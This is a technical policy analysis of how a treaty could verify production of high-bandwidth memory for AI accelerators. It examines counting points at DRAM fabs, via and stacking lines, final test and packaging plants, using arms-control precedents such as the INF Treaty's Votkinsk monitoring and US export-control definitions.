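Suppose a state starts 650,000 DRAM wafers a month and declares that total truthfully, but labels 5 percent of the wafers as DDR5 when they carry HBM core dies. At 26.7 stacks per wafer, those 32,500 wafers would yield about 870,000 stacks a month, enough for about 108,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. At the 15 to 19 stacks per wafer that the KB forecast implies, they would supply roughly 63,000 to 77,000 accelerators.

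Outside estimates would not catch this. The published range for Samsung's total, 650,000 to 700,000, is itself wider than the 32,500 missing wafers.

Random sampling would work much better. If the state declares 170,000 of its wafers as HBM, the other 480,000 are supposed to be ordinary memory, and 6.8 percent of those are mislabelled. When an inspector picks *n* of them at random and a share *p* is false, the chance of finding at least one false wafer is:

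**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With *p* at 6.8 percent, 43 wafers give a 95 percent chance. If the state diverted only a tenth as much, enough for about 11,000 accelerators a month, the inspector would need about 440 for the same chance. Both numbers are small compared with the fab's monthly output, but the calculation assumes the inspector can reach every patterned wafer in the fab. Wafers in the same box usually carry the same design, so the inspector should take each sample from a different box.

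These accelerator figures hold only if the state has enough spare via and stacking capacity to process all the extra wafers. If its lines can process only 10,000 extra wafers a month, the cheating yields about 267,000 stacks instead of 870,000, and the other 22,500 wafers each month go into storage.

### Stored wafers as a hidden reserve

Those 22,500 wafers a month would add up to a stockpile of 270,000 in a year. They could yield about 7.2 million stacks, enough for 900,000 accelerators, without another wafer start. Packed 25 to a standard box, they would fill 10,800 boxes, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

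How soon the state could use the stored wafers depends on where it paused production. If it has formed the vias and finished the wiring, the wafers need only thinning, stacking and testing, which take weeks to a few months. A state could therefore build up the store in secret, give notice, and install stacking lines during the notice period. With lines for an extra 45,000 wafers a month, it could use up the whole store in six months. If it had paused before forming the vias, it would also need via tools.

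A declaration of wafer starts would record each wafer once, and only if the state labelled it correctly. It would not show whether the wafer became a stack, went into storage or was scrapped. The form should therefore also ask for stocks, including unfinished wafers and loose dies, wherever the state keeps them. A state could also declare good wafers faulty and keep them. Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts broken or surplus AI chips as working until the inspectorate certifies their destruction. The annex could apply the same rule to HBM wafers.

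The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for counting an unfinished weapon as a whole one. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under Article VII, if a party stores a missile in separate stages, the longest stage counts as a complete missile (Reagan Library, 1987). An HBM annex could likewise count each stored core-die wafer as the number of stacks it would normally yield. A state would then gain no advantage by leaving wafers unfinished, though the parties would have to agree on a yield.

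### The missile plant at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty also dealt with a factory that made a permitted product much like a banned one. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history of the inspections, the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage inside the canister, which was 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25.

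American inspectors could stay at Votkinsk all year round but could not enter the plant. They watched its exits instead. The treaty's inspection protocol required:

- a perimeter around the site, and a main gate with at most one road and one rail line
- no more than two other exits, with sensors on each
- a Soviet declaration before any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile reached the gate
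- a right to weigh, measure and image the containers, and to open eight of them a year.

X-ray imaging of missiles leaving the Soviet plant at Votkinsk caused a dispute in March 1990. According to the FAS history, the Soviet side had not yet accepted the American X-ray system as operational and moved missiles out without letting inspectors scan them. Experts from both governments met at Votkinsk and agreed on new procedures, and scanning was under way by the end of the month. A fab operator could stall in the same way if the treaty took effect before the parties had agreed on the details of a measurement.

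Scher and colleagues cite this monitoring as a precedent for Article VI, but they concede that a chip's function is harder to judge from its outward appearance. This is less of a problem for patterned wafers than for packaged chips. An inspector at the fab gate could use a microscope to tell HBM dies from DDR5 dies by their size, so the company would not have to admit anyone to the production floor, where its process secrets are most exposed.

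The number of items to inspect is a bigger obstacle. A company that finished 650,000 wafers a month would ship about 26,000 full boxes a month. Opening eight a year would not be enough, because in the example above, eight random boxes from those declared as ordinary memory would have only a 43 percent chance of including a falsely declared one. Inspectors at a fab would need to open dozens of boxes a month or use a machine that could measure the dies on every wafer.

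Finding an HBM wafer would also prove less than finding an SS-20, because HBM would remain legal in declared amounts, whereas a single banned missile leaving Votkinsk would have been a violation. The inspector would have to check each wafer against the label on its box, then check the total against the declaration.

Wafers leave the fab months after they start, so inspectors watching the gate would also lose much of the early warning that is the main reason to count at the fab. At a site such as Icheon, where wafers may go from fab to stacking line without passing an outer gate, inspectors would need a checkpoint between the buildings. Providing for one would be easier in a fab still under construction, such as P5. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA issues design guidelines to make nuclear facilities easier to inspect, and an HBM inspectorate could do the same for fabs.

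## Declaring HBM at via and stacking lines

At a DRAM fab, an inspector has to find the HBM wafers among a larger number of others. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take about 22 percent of the three large makers' DRAM wafer input by the end of 2026, which leaves three or four other wafers for each HBM wafer. Few of those other wafers receive vias, so if states declared HBM at via or stacking lines instead, most of what they reported would be HBM, and inspectors would have fewer products miscounted as HBM to sort out.

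Counting wafers at this stage also reveals changes in product mix. If a maker moves 10,000 wafers a month from DDR5 to 12-high HBM, its wafer starts stay the same, but its via line must process about 9,200 more wafers a month. The rest become top dies, which usually have no vias. However, an inspector would learn of the move later than from an honest declaration at the fab, because wafers spend weeks or months in production before they reach the via tools.

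### Other products with vias or stacked dies

High-capacity server modules are the closest match to HBM because makers stack DDR5 dies and connect them with vias to fit more memory on each module. At a 2024 briefing reproduced by TechPowerUp, SK hynix listed via-based memory as a product separate from HBM.

These modules could distort a count of wafers with vias. A 256-gigabyte module made from 16-gigabit dies contains 160 of them, including those for error correction, which is about as many as in 13 stacks of 12-high HBM. A state that made 100,000 such modules a month would need about 16 million good dies. At SK hynix's DDR5 die size and a yield of 90 percent, it would use about 20,000 wafers a month that never become HBM. The problem should shrink as dies get denser, since makers can now build 128-gigabyte modules from 32-gigabit dies without vias.

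An inspector with a microscope could tell the two kinds of wafer apart because an HBM die needs far more vias. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, while a stack of server dies typically shares four or eight. The annex could set a minimum number of data connections per stack, and states would report products below it separately.

Image sensors are easier to exclude. For many phone cameras, the manufacturer bonds a wafer of light-sensitive pixels to a wafer of circuits, and neither has a DRAM array. Sony announced an exception in 2017, a sensor with a layer of DRAM between the pixels and the logic. But sensor makers generally bond whole wafers, so a stacking count that covers only memory dies already cut from a wafer would exclude their products.

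Logic packages use many of the same techniques. 권 describes a Samsung package that puts a processor and several HBM stacks on a silicon interposer, which is a slice of silicon with wiring and vias. Another joins chips vertically with copper bonds. An inspector could recognise these by the absence of memory cells. Many interposers go into AI accelerators, which Article VI already covers, so an inspection that found one would still be useful.

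The word "stacking" is too broad by itself, because makers of ordinary flash memory also stack dies, but connect them with fine wires along the edges. The annex should therefore specify DRAM dies joined by connections through the silicon.

Even that definition would leave out high-bandwidth flash, which SK hynix and the American company SanDisk are developing. It stacks flash dies for use with AI processors. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *하이닉스, 차세대 메모리 ‘속도’…샌디스크와 HBF 첫 표준 공개* (2026) reports that the first standard, published in August, allows stacks of 8 or 16 dies and speeds of up to 3 terabytes a second. 권's *SK하이닉스 "내년 1월 HBF 규격 공개…구글과 협력 확대* (2026) reports that a further specification is due in January 2027. SK hynix is aiming for at least ten times the capacity of HBM, though flash is slower to access and wears out with repeated writing. The parties would have to decide whether to treat such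 stacks as false positives or count them as a substitute for HBM.

### Two counting points and their tools

Via formation and stacking use different machines, so they should be separate entries on the form. Patel and colleagues list etchers, deposition tools and plating tools for making and filling the vias. To expose the vias, a maker needs grinders and machines that attach wafers to temporary carriers, and must etch again. Stacking needs bonders that can place a die to within a few micrometres or less.

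Via filling is the harder operation to duplicate in secret. HBM makers fill the vias before the wafer's wiring is complete, so a hidden line would have to be inside a DRAM fab or exchange unfinished wafers with one. Via filling also takes experience. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reported in 2024 that TrendForce put Micron's HBM capacity at 20,000 wafers a month, while many brokers had predicted about 40,000 for the end of that year. People in the industry blamed Micron's inexperience with vias.

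Machines that make through-silicon vias are a weak sign of HBM, because makers of interposers and image sensors buy similar equipment. Bonders designed for HBM are a stronger sign. Patel and colleagues write that the South Korean company Hanmi had a near monopoly on these bonders and was SK hynix's only supplier until late 2024, when SK hynix ordered machines from a competitor, Hanwha. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants in protest. Patel and colleagues thought that without the engineers, SK hynix could keep shipping its main products for only months, perhaps weeks.

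A stacking line may therefore depend on regular visits from a company whose records an inspectorate could examine. This method will become less effective as Hanmi's competitors improve their bonders. It also works poorly against a state that bought its machines early, and Patel and colleagues say CXMT had a large stockpile of tools.

### What "HBM capacity" measures

The HBM capacities in press reports are mostly estimates of TSV capacity, in wafers per month. In March 2024 TrendForce expected about 250,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, or 14 percent of all DRAM capacity. Samsung accounted for 130,000 and SK hynix for 120,000. Adding Micron's 20,000 brings the sum to 270,000, so the estimate was evidently rough.

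The table compares those forecasts with later estimates. Most of the 2026 figures come from TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026), which relays Korean press reports.

| Maker | End of 2024, as forecast | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 130,000 | 170,000 at year-end | About 150,000 in use in September; 250,000 planned for year-end |
| SK hynix | 120,000 | 150,000–170,000 late in the year | 150,000–200,000 in September |
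| Micron | 20,000 | 40,000–50,000 | About 100,000 expected by year-end |

SK hynix's range for 2025 combines two estimates. In October, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) put the company's TSV capacity at 150,000, and in December the Korean press put its HBM capacity at 160,000 to 170,000.

*三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026) cites an industry estimate that Samsung is starting an average of about 180,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026 and will start about 250,000 a month in 2027. But Samsung was reportedly processing only 150,000 a month in September, when it was supposed to be expanding. Either one of the estimates is wrong or they count wafers at different steps.

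"TSV capacity" can also refer to different steps at different plants. TrendForce wrote in 2025 that Micron was expanding TSV capacity in Taiwan, Singapore and the United States. Micron's Singapore site has flash fabs and an HBM packaging plant, so its via work is probably exposing vias that another fab has already filled. Adding that capacity to the filling capacity of the fab that supplied the wafers would count the same wafers twice.

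### Samsung's capacity and its output

In May 2024 TrendForce used each company's through-silicon-via (TSV) capacity to forecast how many wafers would go into HBM. This method works only if makers keep their TSV lines busy, and Samsung's experience in 2025 shows how inaccurate it can be.

TrendForce's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges* (2024) put Samsung's capacity at 120,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and a planned 170,000 a year later, which suggests about 145,000 in mid-2025. SK hynix had about 130,000. The table compares these capacities with the market shares that Counterpoint Research calculated for the second quarter of 2025, as Su reports them.

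| Maker | Estimated capacity, mid-2025 | Share of capacity | Share of the HBM market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 145,000 | 45% | 17% |
| SK hynix | 130,000 | 41% | 62% |
| Micron | 45,000 | 14% | 21% |

Micron outsold Samsung with less than a third of its capacity. If Counterpoint measured revenue, Samsung's lower prices explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it. Samsung was struggling to get its HBM3E approved by Nvidia, and TrendForce had warned that the planned expansions depended on such approvals. By October 2024 Samsung had reportedly cut its capacity target for the end of 2025 by more than a tenth, from 200,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Rumored to Cut HBM Production Target by 10%* (2024).

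Under a treaty, a gap like Samsung's could look like diversion. A state might declare large via lines and few stacks because its yields were poor, because customers had rejected its product, or because it was hiding stacks. The capacity figure would not show which explanation was true, so the state should also declare how many wafers each line processed.

Output can recover much faster than a company can build lines. Counterpoint put Samsung's share of HBM revenue at 21 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 33 percent in the second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung Reportedly Ramps 4nm Capacity For Memory Chips*. Samsung's HBM4 yield reportedly rose from about 60 percent to nearly 80 percent in six months. Samsung was using about 75,000 wafers a month for HBM4 in September. Suppose each wafer has 500 dies and the yield is the share of dies that end up in working 12-high stacks.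 The improvement would then raise output from 1.9 million stacks a month to 2.5 million without any new machines. At eight stacks per accelerator, the increase would supply about 78,000 more accelerators a month.

The capacity of a line with poor yields still matters for warning of a build-up, because the other parties should assume that a state leaving the treaty could fix those yields.

### The M10F conversion

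New stacking capacity can appear quickly. In 2025, SK hynix converted a packaging line for ordinary DRAM at its M10F plant in Icheon into one for HBM. TweakTown's *SK hynix HBM expansion*, citing the Korean publication ETNews, reports that this raised the company's HBM capacity from 120,000 wafers a month to 130,000.

According to an unnamed industry insider, SK hynix added or replaced some packaging equipment and changed the materials to suit the new product. It received permits from the local fire department at the end of one month and was in mass production by the time of the report, apparently the following month. It is unclear how long the equipment took to install, but the building, the cleanroom and a trained workforce were already in place.

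At 26.7 stacks per wafer, the extra 10,000 wafers would yield about 267,000 stacks a month, enough for 33,000 accelerators. Over a year, this one converted line could support about 400,000.

The insider mentioned only packaging equipment, but the extra wafers also needed vias, so SK hynix must have had spare via capacity or added some elsewhere, perhaps at M15, where it had been expanding. An inspector who checked only for new via machines could have missed the conversion. Checking only the stacking lines would not have shown whether SK hynix had enough wafers with vias to use the new line.

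M10F was not an isolated case. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* for early 2026 describes major manufacturers repurposing flash-memory facilities to support advanced HBM production. To give the other parties useful warning, the annex would need to cover packaging lines that a maker could convert, and require notice when the maker orders or moves the equipment. In the M10F case, notice only at the start of production would have given them almost no warning.

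### Hiding a via or stacking line

Back-end plants for HBM can be large and expensive, although people often assume that back-end plants are small and cheap. P&T7, SK hynix's packaging and test plant in Cheongju, will cost about as much as the neighbouring DRAM fab, M15X. SK hynix planned to spend more than 20 trillion won on M15X, including 5.3 trillion for construction. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to spend USD13 billion* explains that HBM packaging uses etching, lithography and other steps from chip fabrication, so its plants are larger than typical back-end sites.

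Build times are similar too. SK hynix has allowed about 18 months from groundbreaking to wafer testing at P&T7, and opening the first cleanroom at M15X took about as long. In Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"* (2025), the company says the fab took two years to build, perhaps counting earlier work on the site. Either way, a state could not build a plant of this size unnoticed.

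But a state that wanted to cheat could use a much smaller line. Suppose it diverted 10,000 wafers a month with 400 good dies each. If a bonder placed one die every ten seconds and ran for 600 hours a month, it would place 216,000 dies, so 19 bonders could place all 4 million. These speeds are illustrative, and the line would also need equipment for moulding and testing. Such a line might fit into part of an existing electronics factory.

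The new Indiana plant gives a rough idea of what a line of that size costs. In 2024, SK hynix announced that it would invest $3.87 billion in the plant, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. If the plant handles 300,000 wafers a year, that is about $1.5 billion for each 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Converting an existing line, as at M10F, should cost much less.

Power use would probably help inspectors find a hidden DRAM fab more than a hidden stacking line. Advanced fabs run hundreds of vacuum machines around the clock, and a single extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine draws roughly a megawatt. A stacking line needs no EUV machines. Its cleanroom still uses a lot of electricity to filter and cool air, but so does an ordinary packaging plant or display factory, so power use would not distinguish the stacking line from them.

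But a hidden stacking line is useless without core dies, which need vias. If inspectors had a reliable count of wafers at the via line, the cheating state would have to divert counted wafers or hide a via line as well. It would have to hide that line inside a DRAM fab, where inspectors may already be present.

### Contract packagers

Chinese HBM shows how little outsiders may know about who makes a product. Huawei ships accelerators with its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). In 2025 Patel and colleagues identified XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, as the wafer producer and SJSemi as the packager, and described the operation as research-scale. CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, but the company is reportedly trying out HBM3E production.

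Tom's Hardware also writes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, which is hard to reconcile with AI Frontiers' estimate of 7 million stacks for 2026. Public sources cannot settle how much HBM China can make. A declaration backed by inspections could, but only if it covered companies such as SJSemi that work on other firms' dies.

Contract packagers are well suited to hiding a stacking line because they already have cleanrooms, bonders and many customers. With current bonding methods, they could stack cut core dies without any fab equipment. A packager might also be told that the dies were for server modules. The annex should therefore require each site's operator to declare the site and name the owner of the dies on the form. If the memory maker and the packager both declared the same stacks, those stacks would be counted twice.

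### If makers adopt hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding would probably bring much of the stacking back into fabs or buildings of the same standard. Inspectors would then have fewer places to search for a secret line.

The change is several years away. A packaging executive at SK hynix said in August 2026 that the method would not be ready for HBM4E, which leaves HBM5 as the earliest candidate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Counterpoint expects full-scale use around 2029 or 2030. The industry is also discussing a higher limit for stack thickness, which would let makers keep their current methods longer. Still, SK hynix is preparing early, according to Yu's *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (2026), and reportedly placed its first order for a mass-production system in March, for about 20 billion won (15 million dollars).

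Bonders would then become a less reliable sign of HBM. TSMC and Intel use hybrid bonding for logic chips (大原, 2026, *なぜ巨大チップは歪んで壊れるのか？*), and image-sensor makers use a whole-wafer version. An inspector who found a hybrid bonder would have to check which dies it was joining. Core dies would still need vias to carry signals up the stack, so the change would affect a count at the via line less than one based on today's bonders.

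## Counting finished HBM stacks

Makers test every HBM stack before they sell it, and a state could declare how many pass. Counting finished stacks avoids most of the ambiguities of the earlier stages, because a finished stack has a known capacity and speed, and nobody can turn it back into ordinary memory.

### Final test as a counting point

The test machine already records a result for each stack, so the operator has a count. An inspector can check it against the number of positions on the base wafers. A wafer with 446 positions should produce 446 test results, and the operator should explain any that are missing.

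In a paper on HBM2E, an older generation, Micron explains that customers then have to hire a packaging company to join the tested stack to their processor. Most stacks therefore go straight to a small number of packaging plants. AI Frontiers puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip, so both sides keep careful accounts of the stacks.

The forecast for Samsung's 2026 shipments works out to about 39 million stacks, or more than 100,000 a day, so inspectors would have to rely on machine records and sample checks.

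Inspectors also couldn't rely on watching the factory gate, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. An SK hynix HBM4 stack measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres and is about three quarters of a millimetre tall. The 8,000 stacks for a thousand accelerators would take up less than a litre without their trays. Inspectors have to count the stacks at the test machine, before anyone can carry them out in a bag.

A failed stack may still be useful. The 2015 HBM standard divides a stack into up to eight channels, independent sections with their own data wires, and lets each one be marked as working or not. A state could report a stack with seven good channels as scrap and then use it in a slower accelerator. States should therefore declare failures as well as passes, under the same destruction rule as faulty wafers.

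### The identity number inside each stack

The standard also gives every stack an electronic identity. It comes from JEDEC, the body through which memory makers and their customers agree on common designs. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015) requires each stack to contain an 82-bit register named DEVICE_ID, which includes:

- the maker, with codes for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron
- the place of manufacture, in a code that the maker chooses
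- the year and week of manufacture
- a serial number of 34 bits, enough for about 17 billion stacks
- the memory density, the working channels and the stack height.

A tester reads the register through a small test port by sending an instruction, and the stack returns the bits one at a time. This also works while the memory is in normal use, so an accelerator's processor could report the identities of its own stacks. But JEDEC lets a customer run the memory with the port switched off, so an annex would have to require accelerator designers to keep the port available. To read a loose stack, an inspector would need probes fine enough to touch its microbumps, which in practice means using the maker's test equipment or something like it.

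The register is read-only, so a customer can't overwrite it through the port. But the maker decides what the register contains, and JEDEC's register has no digital signature or other proof that the contents are true. A maker could give two stacks the same serial number, or leave some numbers off its declaration. An inspector who reads the register through an accelerator also has to trust the accelerator's software to report the real number.

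Serial numbers would still help inspectors check that declared accelerators contain declared stacks. If 1 percent of the installed stacks were missing from the makers' lists, a random sample of 299 stacks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing ones. Each sampled stack should come from a different accelerator, since stacks in the same package probably come from the same batch.

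However, inspectors would learn little from the numbers about accelerators in a secret data centre. If a maker duplicated a declared stack and hid the copy there, inspectors would only read the original. A stronger system would put a secret key in each base die, so that inspectors could authenticate the stack much as a bank authenticates a card. That would stop simple copying, but the inspectorate would have to issue the keys itself, because otherwise the maker could create as many as it liked.

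The 2015 standard covers early HBM, and its register is out of date in at least two ways. The register's one bit for stack height can only separate stacks of 2 or 4 dies from stacks of 8, and it has no maker code for CXMT. The annex should therefore list the fields it needs instead of citing a standard.

Marks on the outside of a stack are a weaker alternative. Micron's general guide to part marks describes a date code and, on some products, a unique laser-inscribed number. The trade association SEMI publishes standards for tracking a device through manufacture, test and assembly to the final system. Both could help while the stacks are in transit, but a cooler will usually hide the marks once the accelerator is in use.

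### The American export-control definition

The annex would not have to define HBM from nothing, because the American government has already done so. In December 2024 it restricted sales of HBM to China through Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls. Its entry 3A090.c covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, where:

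**memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)**

If the stack is inside a package, the exporter uses the package's bandwidth and area. The memory counts as HBM whether or not it follows the JEDEC standards. The entry includes HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves as its control interface. It excludes a package that combines HBM with a processor if the package's dominant function is processing. Other entries may cover such a package, depending on its computing power.

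The Bureau of Industry and Security based its threshold on bandwidth density rather than bandwidth so that designers couldn't avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The bureau said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

Current stacks far exceed the threshold. Micron gives the bandwidth of its HBM4 as more than 2.8 terabytes (2,800 gigabytes) a second. On the 141 square millimetres of SK hynix's HBM4 stack, that would be a density of about 20 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, ten times the threshold. The two figures come from different makers, but no plausible difference in size would change the result, because Micron's stack would have to cover 1,400 square millimetres for its density to fall to 2.

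Older stacks come much closer. JEDEC's announcement of a later revision of the 2015 standard gives a maximum bandwidth of 307 gigabytes a second. A stack with that bandwidth and an area of 100 square millimetres would have a density of 3.1 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. That is below 3.3, the limit for a licence exception that allows some exports to packaging plants under strict conditions.

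The bureau has since amended the rules around this definition. In January 2025 it revised the neighbouring paragraph on processors, and amended and clarified the December rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the licence requirement in February. A temporary licence for certain HBM shipments expires on 31 December 2026, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Treaty drafters who borrow the wording should start from the current text and separate the definition from the exceptions, which serve American trade policy.

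### Cases at the edge of the definition

The table applies the December 2024 definition to some awkward products and suggests how a treaty might treat them.

| Product | Under 3A090.c | Suggested treatment in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Stack without a base die | Covered above a density of 2 | Count as a stack |
| Stack with a density of 1.9 | Not covered | Count as a stack |
| Custom HBM with a memory controller in the base die | Probably covered | Count as a stack |
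| Custom HBM whose base die also does AI calculations | Depends on the dominant function | Count as a stack |
| DRAM bonded directly to an accelerator's processor | Not covered | Count the memory when the maker bonds it |
| HBM loosely attached to a trivial processor | Open to dispute | Count as loose stacks |
| Accelerator with GDDR or LPDDR memory | Not covered | Leave to the rules on processors |

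JEDEC's 2015 standard makes the base die optional. A treaty that defined a stack as "a base die and core dies" would not cover any product that moved the base die's functions elsewhere. The American definition avoids this problem because it doesn't mention a base die.

**Stacks just below the threshold.** A maker could bring an HBM4 stack below the threshold by setting it to run at a tenth of its speed, though making the package ten times as large would be absurd. If the buyer could later remove the speed limit, it is unclear which speed would count under the American rule. For processors, the rule specifies the highest rate theoretically possible, but its note on HBM mentions only "the memory bandwidth". A treaty should specify the highest speed that the hardware can support, whatever the setting at the time of sale.

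Otto reports that Micron expects to follow its standard HBM4E with customised versions, which customers are willing to pay more for. Moving the memory controller into the base die shouldn't matter, because the base die would still be a control interface. But if the base die also performed some of the AI calculations, the maker could argue that the product was mainly a processor. States could avoid this argument by counting the memory whatever the base die does.

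Some designs, such as Samsung's proposed zHBM, bond the memory to the processor, so there is no separate stack to count. The plant that bonds them should declare the number of units and the gigabytes in each. Otherwise a state could reduce its declared HBM to zero by switching to this packaging method.

Companies have already exploited the exclusion for packages with processors. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025 several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple chips. The product appeared to comply with the controls, but the buyer in China could easily remove the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis inferred from the companies' revenues, which had returned to normal, that the trade had stopped. That evidence is indirect, and a treaty inspectorate should be able to check directly by opening a few packages.

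GDDR is memory for graphics cards, and LPDDR is memory for phones and laptops. A typical GDDR6 chip transfers 72 gigabytes a second from a package of about 168 square millimetres, or about 0.4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. LPDDR's density is similarly low. Yet both appear in AI accelerators. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre accelerator from 2023, uses 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, and Qualcomm has announced an accelerator with 768 gigabytes of LPDDR.

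These accelerators are slower at reading a large model. According to Micron's HBM2E paper, wiring on a circuit board limits a processor to about 384 data lines. The L40S uses 384 lines and reaches 864 gigabytes a second, about a quarter of the H100's rate. Newer graphics cards have reached about 1,800 gigabytes a second over 512 lines, so the gap isn't fixed. But lowering the threshold enough to include GDDR would bring in millions of gaming cards, so it would be better to cover these accelerators through their processors.

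For the treaty itself, a physical description may be safer than a density threshold. The annex could cover any stack of two or more DRAM dies joined by connections through the silicon, with or without a base die, that has at least 128 data connections. That minimum would exclude stacks of server memory. A minimum of 1,024 could miss some HBM, because JEDEC's 2015 standard allows stacks with fewer than eight channels, and each channel has 128 data connections.

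The annex also has to specify when a stack counts. A stack should count when the maker completes its final test or moves the stack out of the building, whichever comes first. If stacks counted only after passing the final test, a state could keep them out of the count by skipping the test.

### Stacks, gigabytes and bandwidth

Stacks are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of how much memory they hold. Micron's 12-high HBM3E holds 50% more than its 8-high version, but the company lists the same bandwidth for both, more than 1.2 terabytes a second, in *a perspective shift from computation to cognition* and on a product page. Extra dies add capacity but not bandwidth, because all the dies share the same connection to the processor.

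Suppose a state has 48 million good core dies of 3 gigabytes each and loses none in stacking. The table shows what it could declare at each stack height, assuming a 16-high version has the same bandwidth.

| Core dies per stack | Stacks | Gigabytes in total | Total bandwidth (TB/s) | Accelerators with eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 million | 144 million | 7.2 million | 750,000 |
| 12 | 4 million | 144 million | 4.8 million | 500,000 |
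| 16 | 3 million | 144 million | 3.6 million | 375,000 |

Going from 8 to 16 dies per stack halves the number of stacks and the total bandwidth but leaves the total gigabytes unchanged. The 375,000 accelerators with 16-die stacks would have 384 gigabytes each, compared with 192 for the 750,000 accelerators with 8-die stacks. Each accelerator with 16-die stacks could hold a larger model but would read its memory no faster.

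Any limit in a single unit would therefore push makers towards a particular design. Under a limit on stacks, they would build taller ones. With a limit of 3 million stacks, the state in the example could have 72 million gigabytes if the stacks were 8-high and 144 million if they were 16-high. If the limit were on gigabytes instead, the state could get twice the bandwidth by choosing short stacks.

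Counting gigabytes also misses improvements in speed between generations. The revised JEDEC standard allowed 24-gigabyte stacks running at up to 307 gigabytes a second. Micron's 24-gigabyte HBM3E is about four times as fast, so a state could replace the older stacks with it and report no change in capacity.

The form should list the number of stacks of each model and that model's capacity and maximum bandwidth. Inspectors can count the stacks, and anyone can then calculate total capacity and total bandwidth. For a production cap, the parties could limit gigabytes and bandwidth together.

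They should take care with the units. The American rule of December 2024 also defines advanced DRAM, and one criterion is a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. But a note to that definition requires capacity to be measured in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. A 36-gigabyte stack with an area of 141 square millimetres has 2.0 gigabits per square millimetre, well above the limit, or 0.26 gigabytes per square millimetre, just below it.

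### Checks at the plants that package accelerators

The packaging plant provides a second count that doesn't depend on the memory maker. It receives stacks from the maker and processors from a foundry, and each model of accelerator uses a fixed number of stacks. So the plant's figures should satisfy:

**stacks received = stacks in accelerators shipped + stacks in scrapped packages + increase in stock**

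The American licence exception already requires a check of this kind. The exporter must sell the HBM directly to the company that designed the final product and ship it directly to the packaging plant. If an American or allied company owns the plant, the plant must confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the designer. Any other plant must return the packages to the exporter, which checks that the HBM inside matches what it shipped.

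If the difference is more than 1 percent, the exporter must resolve it before sending the packages on or supplying that designer or plant again. An exporter that can't resolve the difference has 60 days from finding it to report the dates and quantities to the government. Exporters also use a separate code for these shipments in their customs filings, as the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) explains, so officials can find them easily.

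This is a useful model, although it applies only to slower HBM and the bureau expected only ten discrepancy reports a year. Its tolerance is too loose for tracking individual accelerators. Suppose a plant receives 800,000 stacks in a month. It ships 97,000 accelerators and scraps 2,000 failed packages, each with eight stacks. That accounts for 792,000 stacks, so the other 8,000 should be in the storeroom. If the inspector finds only 1,000, the missing 7,000 are less than 1 percent of the total but enough for 875 accelerators. One percent of Samsung's forecast shipments for 2026 would be about 390,000 stacks, enough for nearly 49,000 accelerators.

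A treaty could demand an exact match, because the plant handles whole stacks and can record each serial number. Scrap would be the weak point, since a package that fails because of its processor may still contain eight good stacks. Inspectors should watch such packages being destroyed or keep them under seal.

This check can be applied to Huawei using only public estimates. *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck* (Li, Anderson and colleagues) quotes SemiAnalysis's forecast that Huawei would make about 805,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and 300,000 in 2026. At eight stacks each, these accelerators would use about 8.8 million of the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies had stockpiled.

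At least 4.2 million stacks are left over. Huawei may have put some into earlier accelerators and lost others in packaging, and AI Frontiers names Baidu as another buyer. Public figures can't show how many stacks each explanation accounts for. An inspector with the packaging plants' receipts could calculate this, and would probably also find any remaining stock.

The sources also disagree about who supplied the stacks. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung, while Li and colleagues put Samsung's deliveries at 11.4 million. The difference of 1.6 million stacks is enough for 200,000 accelerators. Anyone able to read the maker code in each stack could settle the question.

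### What a count of stacks leaves out

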